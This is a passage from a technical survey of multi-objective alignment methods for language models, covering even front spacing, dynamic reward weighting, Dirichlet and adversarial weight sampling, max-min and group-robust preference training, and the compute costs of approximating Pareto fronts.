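In the running example with β = 0.1, six evenly spaced outcomes from equal weights to (1, 0) require helpfulness weights of about 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63 and 1. Three of these weights lie strictly between 0.5 and 0.6, where a sweep in steps of 0.1 has none.

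Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated curve shrinks to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of gaps between outcomes. The proof covers two objectives and makes three main assumptions. In a suitable representation, the objectives must be strongly convex, so that each weight has one optimum. The optimum must change smoothly with the weight. It must also always move when the weight changes, which it would not do if every possible change to the policy improved both objectives or worsened both. A KL penalty ensures convexity in problems with finitely many states and actions, if the policy visits every state often enough. A language model's limited network and noisy PPO updates may violate these conditions. Training must also bring each model close enough to its optimum, or SURF will measure the spacing of insufficiently trained models.

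The only language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarize Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. After a shared warm start, each of six models had a budget of 12 PPO epochs. SURF trained on evenly spaced weights for the first five epochs and on corrected weights for the other seven, leaving the two endpoints fixed.

| Method | Hypervolume | Largest gap divided by smallest |
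|---|---|---|
| SURF | 4.03 | 2.9 |
| Evenly spaced weights | 3.76 | 5.9 |
| Interpolation between the two endpoint models | 0.75 | 161 |

The improvement in spacing is promising but uncertain, because SURF's gap ratio had a standard deviation of 5.4 over ten batches of 64 prompts. This pair of rewards is also a weak test of trade-offs. When Lee and colleagues scored another model's summaries with the same two reward models, both ranked 44% of response pairs the same way, close to the 50% expected by chance. The rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness matched on 26% of pairs.

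Jiang and colleagues left OLS out of this experiment because of the computation it requires, but they compared it with SURF on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which an agent trades treasure against travel time. The gap ratio was 1.5 for SURF, 17 for evenly spaced weights and 27 for OLS. As the design of OLS would suggest, its policies were unevenly spread but good, with twice the hypervolume of those from evenly spaced weights and nearly as much as SURF's.

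Even spacing is most useful for someone who wants to choose from a list of actual outcomes. The spacing depends on the units of the rewards, because multiplying one reward by 5 changes the distances between points. Even spacing also doesn't require a weighted sum. On two non-convex test fronts, a weighted sum found only the endpoints, while Tchebycheff scalarization found 16 distinct points, and SURF made their spacing almost perfectly even.

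### Changing the weights during a run

Dynamic reward weighting changes the balance of rewards, or their overall strength, while a single model trains. The main argument for it is that some objectives are easier to learn than others, so with fixed weights, part of each update keeps going toward objectives on which the model has little left to learn.

*SAW* weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch. For a pass-or-fail reward, this ratio is 1 when half the responses pass and 0.23 when 95% pass, so rewards that the model seldom earns get more weight. On a tool-calling benchmark, *SAW* raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in four comparisons with fixed weights, two using GRPO and two using GDPO.

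Multiplying a reward by a positive factor doesn't change its coefficient of variation, but adding a constant does. SAW therefore subtracts the lowest possible score first. A learned reward model has no known minimum, and using the lowest score in the batch instead means one unusually bad response can change all the weights.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two methods. The first keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by

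$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest model adds to the front of earlier checkpoints. The factor is 0.5 when the model adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a great deal. It is the same for every objective, so it changes the size of the updates but not the balance between rewards.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They tried three sets of weights with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. With the multiplier, the average score improved on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. In one of those four, which used GRPO, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. But standard GRPO's normalization cancels any factor that all responses share. If the code follows the formulas, the multiplier had no effect in that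 run, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

The second method uses gradients to estimate how much learning from each objective contributes to overall improvement, then moves weight toward the objectives that contribute most. On the same mathematics task with GRPO, its Pareto fronts dominated those from three fixed sets of weights.

Lu and colleagues argue that changing the weights during training can reach trade-offs that no fixed weights can. For average rewards, this would require part of the Pareto front to curve inward, which only the network's limits could cause. A better explanation for the gains may be that changing the weights makes optimization easier. The developer also gives up control over the exchange rate between rewards, because the adjustments help determine which trade-off the model ends up with.

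### Sampling weights for a conditioned policy

A conditioned policy needs a distribution of preference vectors for training. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

$$p(w) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{M} w_i^{\,\alpha_i - 1}, \qquad \alpha_i > 0$$

The average weight on objective $i$ is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all the α's. Multiplying every α by the same number leaves these averages unchanged but alters the concentration, which is how tightly the samples cluster around them. For two objectives with equal α's:

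| Distribution | Helpfulness weight between 0.3 and 0.7 | Below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.5, 0.5) | 26% | 41% |
| Dir(1, 1), uniform | 40% | 20% |
| Dir(5, 5) | 80% | 0.2% |

The choice of training weights matters when limited capacity or training time keeps the model from learning every trade-off equally well. Suppose 10% of the sampled preference vectors are hard to satisfy. A change that raises the weighted reward by 0.1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 on the hard ones still raises the average by 0.08, so training pushes the model toward it.

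The best concentration is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues point out that MO-ODPO worked best with a concentration of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Steering improved for CLP's prompt-conditioned baseline as the distribution narrowed.

### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues let the distribution change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one prompt-conditioned policy for the worst distribution in a Dirichlet family:

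$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w \cdot J(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, w))\,\big]$$

They call the part that updates α an adversary, because it looks for weights at which the policy does badly. Training starts from the uniform distribution and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and a preference vector for each, and generate a response to each prompt with its weights written in front.
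2. Score each response against the other seven on every objective. The score is a smoothed rank between 0 and 1, which keeps a reward with a large scale from dominating. The weighted sum of these scores is the payoff $R_j$.
3. Update the distribution with

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp(-\eta\, \hat g_i), \qquad \hat g_i = \frac18 \sum_{j=1}^{8} \big(R_j - \bar R\big)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$

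4. Draw new preference vectors from the updated distribution for 64 prompts, generate responses, and train the policy on the weighted rewards with PPO.

The quantity $\hat g_i$ estimates the covariance between the payoff and the logarithm of the weight on objective $i$. If responses with a high weight on humor get low payoffs, this covariance is negative and the α for humor rises, so later samples put more weight on humor. If weights near the middle get the lowest payoffs, both α's tend to rise and the distribution narrows around the middle. The learning rate η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three, and each α must stay between 0.001 and 100.

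An adversary that always picked the single worst preference vector could jump across the simplex between updates, and each update would improve the model only at that point. The Dirichlet distribution spreads training over nearby vectors, but with two objectives it can't concentrate on two separate regions in the interior.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B. The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five seeds. The first two pairs of objectives use BeaverTails, and the third uses Reddit summaries. Like Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups interpolates between expert models, but it trains each expert on a mixture of rewards.

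| Method | Harmless, helpful | Humor, helpful | Summary quality, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO's front also matched or exceeded that of separate MORLHF models on the assistant tasks, with much less training. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups is well within the variation between seeds. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with one even less related to faithfulness, MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point, and even separate MORLHF runs spread out only slightly.

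The baselines in these comparisons differ from MAESTRO in several ways besides the adversary, but an ablation isolates the adversary's effect. Lee and colleagues trained the same policy on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with each of the three fixed distributions in the table above. Dir(5, 5) was the best of the three for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair, but the worst for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO's front covered the same range as Dir(5, 5)'s on harmlessness and helpfulness, with a better trade-off at every point, and was better than those of all three fixed distributions on humor and helpfulness.

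This is good evidence that none of these three distributions suits both pairs. It is weaker evidence that the search for the worst weights caused the improvement, since an intermediate choice such as Dir(2, 2) might have done as well. A useful control would change α during training independently of the rewards.

### Low rewards and undertrained weights

A low weighted reward can mean that the policy needs more training at those weights, or that no policy can get a high reward there. In the running example without a KL penalty, the best possible weighted reward is 1 at either end of the simplex and falls to a minimum of 0.5 at equal weights. Such a dip is common because the best achievable reward is a convex function of the weights.

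This can focus training on weights where the policy can't improve. Suppose a conditioned policy is already optimal at equal weights, but at (0.9, 0.1) it gives A only 75% of the time and B otherwise. It earns a reward of 0.5 at equal weights and 0.7 at (0.9, 0.1). The adversary therefore favors equal weights, even though the policy falls 0.2 short of the best possible reward at (0.9, 0.1).

The worst-case objective also barely rewards a policy for following the weights. A policy that always mixes A and B evenly earns 0.5 at every preference vector, and no policy can earn more at equal weights, so ignoring the weights is optimal if only the worst preference vector counts. Limiting the concentration helps slightly, because the adversary can't put all its samples at one point. At Dir(100, 100), the tightest symmetric distribution MAESTRO allows, a perfectly conditioned policy would average 0.53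 and the even mixture 0.50.

Scoring by rank only partly solves the problem. Lee and colleagues show that when rewards in a batch are close together, the payoff is roughly the weighted reward minus $w \cdot \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the batch's average reward vector. Subtracting this term corrects for one objective having higher scores overall, but the term is linear in the weights, so it can't remove the dip in the middle. In the running example, if the average is (0.5, 0.5), the term is 0.5 at every preference vector.

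Lee and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best reward at every weight vector is also within ε of the best worst-case result. They acknowledge that a policy with the best worst case may still be poor at many weight vectors. If the network can represent one policy that is optimal at every weight vector, sampling the wrong ones only slows training, because that policy is optimal under any distribution. The choice of distribution matters most when the network can't represent such a policy, and in that case they describe the adversary's score as a heuristic.

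Sampling near the middle still makes sense because, with a small β, the optimal policy changes fastest where the objectives are nearly tied, and a model may need more examples there to learn the transition. This could explain why Dir(5, 5) worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness.

On BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues found much higher weighted rewards at the ends of the simplex than near the middle, which they say leads MAESTRO's adversary to concentrate on the interior. This doesn't explain their result for humor and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, where fixing the distribution near the middle produced the worst of the three fronts. The datasets differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that MAESTRO may benefit from varying the distribution over time as well as from finding hard weights.

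A better signal would be the shortfall from the best achievable reward. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) computes separate solutions for different weights, repeatedly adding the weights with the largest upper bound on regret, the loss from using an existing solution instead of the best one. For a conditioned language model, a few separate MORLHF runs could provide a similar bound, because the best reward at weights between two solved ones can't exceed a straight line between their values. The bound would be reliable only if those runs came close to their optimum, and the runs would use some of the compute saved by training a single model.

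## Protecting the worst-off group or objective

A weighted sum can give some users zero reward. In the running example, suppose 90% of users care only about helpfulness and 10% only about harmlessness. Maximizing the average reward across users then means using weights of (0.9, 0.1), and without a KL penalty the model always gives the full answer A. The first group gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0, for an average of 0.9.

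Max-min training instead maximizes the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; J_g(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $J_g(\pi)$ is the average reward of group $g$, measured with that group's own reward function. In the example, again without a KL penalty, the solution is the even mixture of A and the refusal B. Both groups get 0.5, so the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so the solution would be the same if the second group made up only 1% of users.

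The index $g$ can run over objectives instead of groups. Max-min training is then Tchebycheff scalarization with equal weights and the same ideal value for every objective.

### An adversary that chooses the weights

The smallest of several numbers equals their smallest weighted average, which puts all the weight on the smallest one. We can therefore think of an adversary who picks weights $\lambda$ to make the policy look as bad as possible:

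$$\max_\pi \min_\lambda \Big[\sum_g \lambda_g J_g(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big] \;=\; \min_\lambda \max_\pi \Big[\sum_g \lambda_g J_g(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The left side restates the max-min problem. On the right, the adversary chooses the weights first, and the policy is then optimized for them. *MPO* (Wang, Gui et al., 2025) derives the equality from Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because the bracketed expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy.

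For fixed weights, the inner maximization on the right is the ordinary MORLHF problem. With a KL penalty, the max-min policy is therefore the optimum $\pi_w$ for the adversary's weights, those whose best achievable value is lowest. As with other nonlinear rules applied to averages, MORLHF could reach the same policy if the developer knew these weights and the model could represent any distribution over responses.

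In the example without a KL penalty, the best weighted reward is the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Its minimum is 0.5, at equal weights, which matches the max-min value. However, these weights don't single out the even mixture. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 makes them select one policy, which gives both groups 0.48.

MAESTRO also has an adversary that looks for bad weights, but its policy takes the weights as input and can adapt to them, whereas in plain max-min training one policy has to serve every group.

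### Groups hidden in the preference data

A preference dataset often contains comparisons from several groups without recording who belongs to which. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to such data learns the average preference probability, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. In the running example, the first group prefers A to B 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, so the average, weighted 90/10, is 68%. The learned reward is then 0.78 higher for A, and at β = 0.1 the trained policy makes A more than 2,000 times as likely as B.

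Their "impossibility result" puts a lower limit on how much this costs a group $u$. The alignment gap is the KL-penalized reward of a policy made for that group minus the reward the group gets from the single-reward policy. The theorem states that

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\beta^2}\; \epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $c$ depends on the policy class and the features used to predict rewards. The number ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preference distributions. With more groups, it is positive only if group $u$ differs from some other group by more than any third group differs from that same group. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards that are linear in bounded features.

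The exact form of the bound is doubtful. The proof sketch squares the error in the learned reward, which would give a smaller number, $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. A more basic limitation is that the theorem uses a policy tailored to one group as its comparison. If two groups have different optimal policies, any single policy, including the max-min policy, leaves at least one of them with a gap. In the example, the max-min policy gives each group 0.5, while a tailored one would give it 1. So the theorem shows that pooled feedback can fail a minority, but the case for max-min training rests on a value judgment. Chakraborty and colleagues take that judgment from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximize the smallest utility.

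### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF first has to find the groups. It uses a version of expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between guessing hidden labels and fitting a model to them:

1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that gives that user's choices the highest probability.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned users.
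4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The method needs several comparisons from each user. In the running example, a single comparison of A and B would put 27% of users in the wrong group even if both reward models were perfect. With nine independent comparisons, the error falls to about 7%.

Policy training then alternates between estimating every group's average reward under the current policy and taking a PPO step to raise the lowest one, with the usual KL penalty. When another group becomes the worst off, the next step targets that group's reward. Over many steps, each group's share of the updates roughly matches its weight under the adversary.

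The first experiment used GPT-2 to write movie reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% favored positive sentiment and 20% favored brevity. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users from three pairs of groups. The expectation-maximization step sorted all users into the correct groups by its fourth iteration. A single reward model became much less accurate for the minority as the group sizes became uneven. With groups of equal size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

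The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B for the first and second group in each pair, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the last row, the second group is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

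MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 model. But the paper describes an even split of users for the expectation-maximization step, so the 1:1 model is probably the fairer baseline, and that group gains only 2 to 8 points over it. The evaluation used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. This noise may also explain why the majority seems to lose nothing, since a real conflict between the groups should lower the majority's win rate.

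### Raising the weight of groups with high loss

Group-robust DPO applies the worst-case idea to preference losses and needs no reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the group's preference pairs. (The method is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the same initials.) Each training step samples a pair from the pooled data, so larger groups come up more often. The code multiplies the weight of that pair's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and then takes a DPO step in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses over many steps end up with most of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues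 prove that the error of the averaged parameters shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex, which holds when only the last layer of the network changes.

This method, unlike MaxMin-RLHF, puts the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. In the running example, it could give A to the first group and B to the second. Ramesh and colleagues show that if the model could represent any policy, solving the robust problem would give the ordinary optimum for each group. The worst-case objective therefore matters only because the network is limited or because some groups have less data or preferences that are harder to learn.

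They tested the method on survey questions with Gemma-2B, treating respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as five groups. They replaced DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO), a squared loss that gives the difference in log-ratios a finite target. Over five seeds, the robust version had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and more similar losses across groups. Two groups received most of the weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which have some of the larger datasets, so the worst-off group need not be small.

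A high loss does not always mean that the model serves a group badly. Suppose one group chooses at random and another prefers one response 73% of the time. The first group's loss can't fall below 0.69, whereas the second group's can reach 0.58. Once the second group's loss drops below 0.69, the weight moves to the first group, where training can't help. Further improvement for the second group then has no effect on the objective.

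To make up for sampling small groups less often, the code multiplies each example's loss and gradient by $N/N_g$, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group. For a group with 1% of the data this factor is 100, so a few mislabeled pairs can change both the group weights and the model substantially.

Jian and Yang (2026) try to make the worst-case approach less sensitive to noise with tri-level preference optimization (*TPO*). The method limits how far the group weights may move from the groups' shares of the training data. It also assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels could be wrong, which adds a penalty on confident preferences, and it trains on prompt representations altered slightly to raise the loss. With the penalty, the loss on a pair with a single label has a minimum at a finite implied reward difference (2.9 when ρ = 0.05), which ordinary DPO lacks.

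Jian and Yang formed the groups in their main experiment by clustering the text of prompts and responses into six sets, so the groups are kinds of conversation rather than people. They also tested the group weights alone, a version they describe as including group-robust DPO as a special case. In ten comparisons with ordinary DPO, this version changed the worst group's accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the full method gained 3.5 to 7.3 points, mostly from altering the prompts. This suggests that the worst group's problem in this experiment was mostly poor generalization, which reweighting doesn't fix. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data from that group.

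### Comparing one group's reward with another's

To find the worst-off group, a developer has to compare rewards between groups, and preference data don't support such comparisons. Adding a constant to one reward doesn't change which policy maximizes a weighted sum, but it can completely change the max-min solution. If we add 1 to every helpfulness score in the running example, the helpfulness group never looks worse off, so the max-min solution is to always refuse.

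One remedy is to measure each group's shortfall from the best it could get. Wang and colleagues do this with

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(r_k(x,y')/\beta\big)\big]$$

The subtracted term is the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could earn on objective $k$ for the prompt, so constants cancel. They say that this puts the rewards on a shared scale, but multiplying a reward by 5 still changes the solution. The table shows the max-min outcome in the original units, as β approaches zero:

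| Change to the helpfulness reward | Max-min on rewards | Max-min on shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Add 1 | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Multiply by 5 | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.83, 0.17) |

Inflating a group's scale hurts the group in the middle column, because it appears well off already, but helps it in the last column, because every refusal looks like a large loss. A developer could divide each shortfall by the gap between the group's best and worst outcomes, but this assumes that the gap matters equally to every group. Normalizing rewards during training, as GDPO does, balances their influence on the updates but doesn't determine whether one group's gain is worth another's loss.

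### Combining policies that already exist

The shortfall on each objective is proportional to a KL divergence. The normalized reward equals β times the log-ratio of the policy trained for that objective alone, $\pi_k$, to the reference model. Subtracting the KL penalty and averaging therefore leaves $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$. The max-min policy minimizes its largest KL divergence from any of the single-objective policies.

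MPO (Mixing Preference Optimization) uses this to avoid further reinforcement learning. For given weights, the optimum is the weighted geometric mean of the single-objective policies, so only the weights remain unknown:

1. Train one policy per objective with RLHF or DPO, using the same reference model and β.
2. Sample a prompt, and several responses to it from the reference model.
3. Use them to estimate how the logarithm of the geometric mean's total probability, before rescaling, changes with each weight. Adjust the weights to lower it.
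4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, average the weights over all steps, and combine the policies with these weights.

With a movie-review model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the weight on sentiment settled at 0.386. This gave a better max-min value than any of six other weights from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The table gives win rates against the reference model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rewarded Soups weights the three single-objective models equally.

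| Method | β | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both values of β. But at β = 0.1, all three methods made the model less helpful than the reference model, and although MPO's minimum was 1.5 points higher than that of Rewarded Soups, its harmlessness score was 6.3 points lower. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is also imperfect, because that model was trained with public reward models, while MPO's policies were trained on preference pairs.

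At β = 0.1, MPO gave the humor policy a weight of almost zero because the harmlessness policy already scored well on humor. A max-min rule gives no weight to an objective that is never the worst. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires keeping several policies in memory and finding new weights whenever an objective is added.

### What the majority gives up

Moving from A to the even mixture raises the reward of each user in the 10% group by 0.5 and lowers the reward of each user in the 90% group by the same amount, so nine times as many users lose as gain. Someone who accepts the egalitarian rule will see this as necessary for fairness, but many people would want the choice to depend partly on how many users lose.

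Ramesh and colleagues admit that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and propose a compromise between the average and the worst case:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g) \;+\; \chi\, \max_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

The developer chooses the group weights $\mu_g$ and a number χ between 0 and 1. The adversary cannot reduce the weight of group $g$ below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. The limit on the group weights in TPO serves a similar purpose.

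Combining two rules in this way doesn't always produce an outcome between theirs. If we apply the same formula to rewards in the 90/10 example, without a KL penalty, always giving A scores $0.9(1-\chi)$ and the even mixture scores 0.5. The model always gives A until χ reaches about 0.44, then switches to the even mixture. With TPO's kind of limit, it switches when the adversary can move 0.4 of the weight from the majority to the minority. On a curved front, the change would be more gradual. A developer who wants (0.7, 0.3) could set a floor of 0.3 on the minority's reward, as MOPO does for secondary objectives.

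### Serving each group separately

With the even mixture, every user gets the wrong response half of the time. If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can give A to the first group and B to the second, and both get a reward of 1. Each group then has its own point on the front, and neither has to give up reward for the other.

This is harder when groups overlap. A user may be young, a parent and an expert, yet can receive only one policy. Treating every combination as a separate group would split 10 overlapping groups into as many as 1,024, most of them with little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm for this case, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and it keeps one probability distribution over these responses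 for each group. Each round works as follows:

1. Take a new user and form a weighted average of the distributions for all the user's groups.
2. Ask the user to compare two responses.
3. Use the answer to update the distribution and weight of every group the user belongs to.

The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. To judge it, Brodkey and colleagues use distortion, which divides the average utility that a group would get from its best single distribution by what it gets from the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means that the two are equal. Comparisons alone can't always achieve this because they reveal little about how strongly people feel. As the number of users grows, the limit on the distortion of every group approaches

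$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

where utilities lie between 0 and 1, and κ, which can be any positive number, measures how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility. The limit is 1.08 for κ = 1 and 2.07 for κ = 4. It rises with κ because a user who always picks the better response chooses the same way whether the difference is slight or enormous. No algorithm can guarantee a better factor when group membership says nothing about preferences. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1.

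This guarantee is stronger than a max-min guarantee because it compares each group with its own best outcome, so one group that is hard to please doesn't lower the standard for the others. The statistical error is still larger for small groups because it depends on the number of sampled users in the group. Reaching the same error for a group with 1% of users as for the whole population takes a total sample about 100 times as large. Adding more groups increases the error only slightly, because their number enters only through a logarithm.

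Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups. The average distortion for the worst group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a single distribution that no other beats in average pairwise preference. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group was served better by random choice than by the single policy from Nash learning. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to one question while imitating people of different ages and backgrounds, and the worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. Neither study trained a language model or included a max-min method. GLHF also requires the groups to be known in advance and each user's memberships to be available at deployment.

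People within a group disagree too. In the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the preferred response was each country's most popular answer, which leaves out minority views within a country. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead try to reproduce the spread of views. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, trains the model to first state an opinion, with probabilities that match each opinion's share of the group, and then write a response that fits it. When they used ordinary DPO, the reward margin in favor of minority responses was negative and got worse during training. This is expected on conflicting pairs, where raising the margin for the majority's response lowers it for the minority's.

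For the 90/10 example, the approaches compare as follows:

| Policy | First group (90%) | Second group (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average: always A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Matching shares: A 90%, B 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Max-min: half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Separate: A for the first group, B for the second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matching shares makes sense when the model's task is to represent a population's opinions. It is hard to defend here as a way of serving users, because it lowers the average and still gives the minority the wrong response 90% of the time.

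The last row looks best only because the table leaves out everyone except the user. Separate policies work well for differences in taste, such as tone or length. But if a full answer to a risky request endangers other people, giving it to everyone who wants it doesn't resolve the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer still has to choose a trade-off on behalf of the people at risk. Max-min training is one way to give weight to their interests if the training data include a reward for those interests.

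## What a front costs and how its coverage is measured

The number of preference vectors in a grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights move in $s$ equal steps from 0 to 1, a grid for $M$ objectives contains

$$\binom{s+M-1}{M-1}$$

vectors. With steps of 0.1, this comes to 11 for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. Doubling the step size to 0.2 still leaves 126 vectors for five objectives. MORLHF and MODPO need a training run for each of them.

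### Training, storage and inference

For $N$ preference vectors and $M$ objectives, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Approach | Training runs | Stored models | Work for each new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per preference vector | $N$ | $N$ | One model |
| One expert per objective, parameters averaged | $M$ | $M$ | One model |
| One expert per objective, predictions combined | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ models |
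| One conditioned model | 1 | 1 | One model |

Lee and colleagues measured the resources needed to train for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. They used Llama-2-7B and an 80 GB A100 GPU.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 1 | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

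Each MORLHF run took about 9.3 hours, as did training each of the two experts in Rewarded Soups. At that rate, 66 runs would take about 610 GPU hours, and 1,001 runs would take one GPU more than a year. Like MAESTRO, Panacea and RiC produce a single model, but they took twice as long because of extra training stages or epochs.

These figures come from MAESTRO's developers and describe one small model from 2023. They also don't compare equal amounts of training per trade-off, because MORLHF uses a whole run for each preference vector, whereas MAESTRO divides one run among all of them. Sharing a run works well if most of what the model learns is useful at every weight. A developer who needs only one trade-off saves almost no compute by training a conditioned model, and the savings grow with each additional trade-off. Separate runs that need less compute also narrow the gap. If MODPO's saving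 of more than two thirds carried over to this setting, training 11 models would take less than 34 GPU hours.

Karouzos and Aletras instead count the responses that a model generates during training, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. For two objectives with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix and prompt conditioning each needed 32,000 responses. Merging two experts needed 64,000, routing between experts needed 96,000, and training five separate models needed 160,000. The count leaves out differences in how long each response or update takes.

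Storing many models is less of a problem than it may seem, because developers often train small adapters instead of full copies. A full copy of a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 18 GB at two bytes per parameter. Each adapter in the experiments by Karouzos and Aletras has 6.6 million parameters, or about 13 MB, so 1,001 of them would take up less space than one full copy of the base model.

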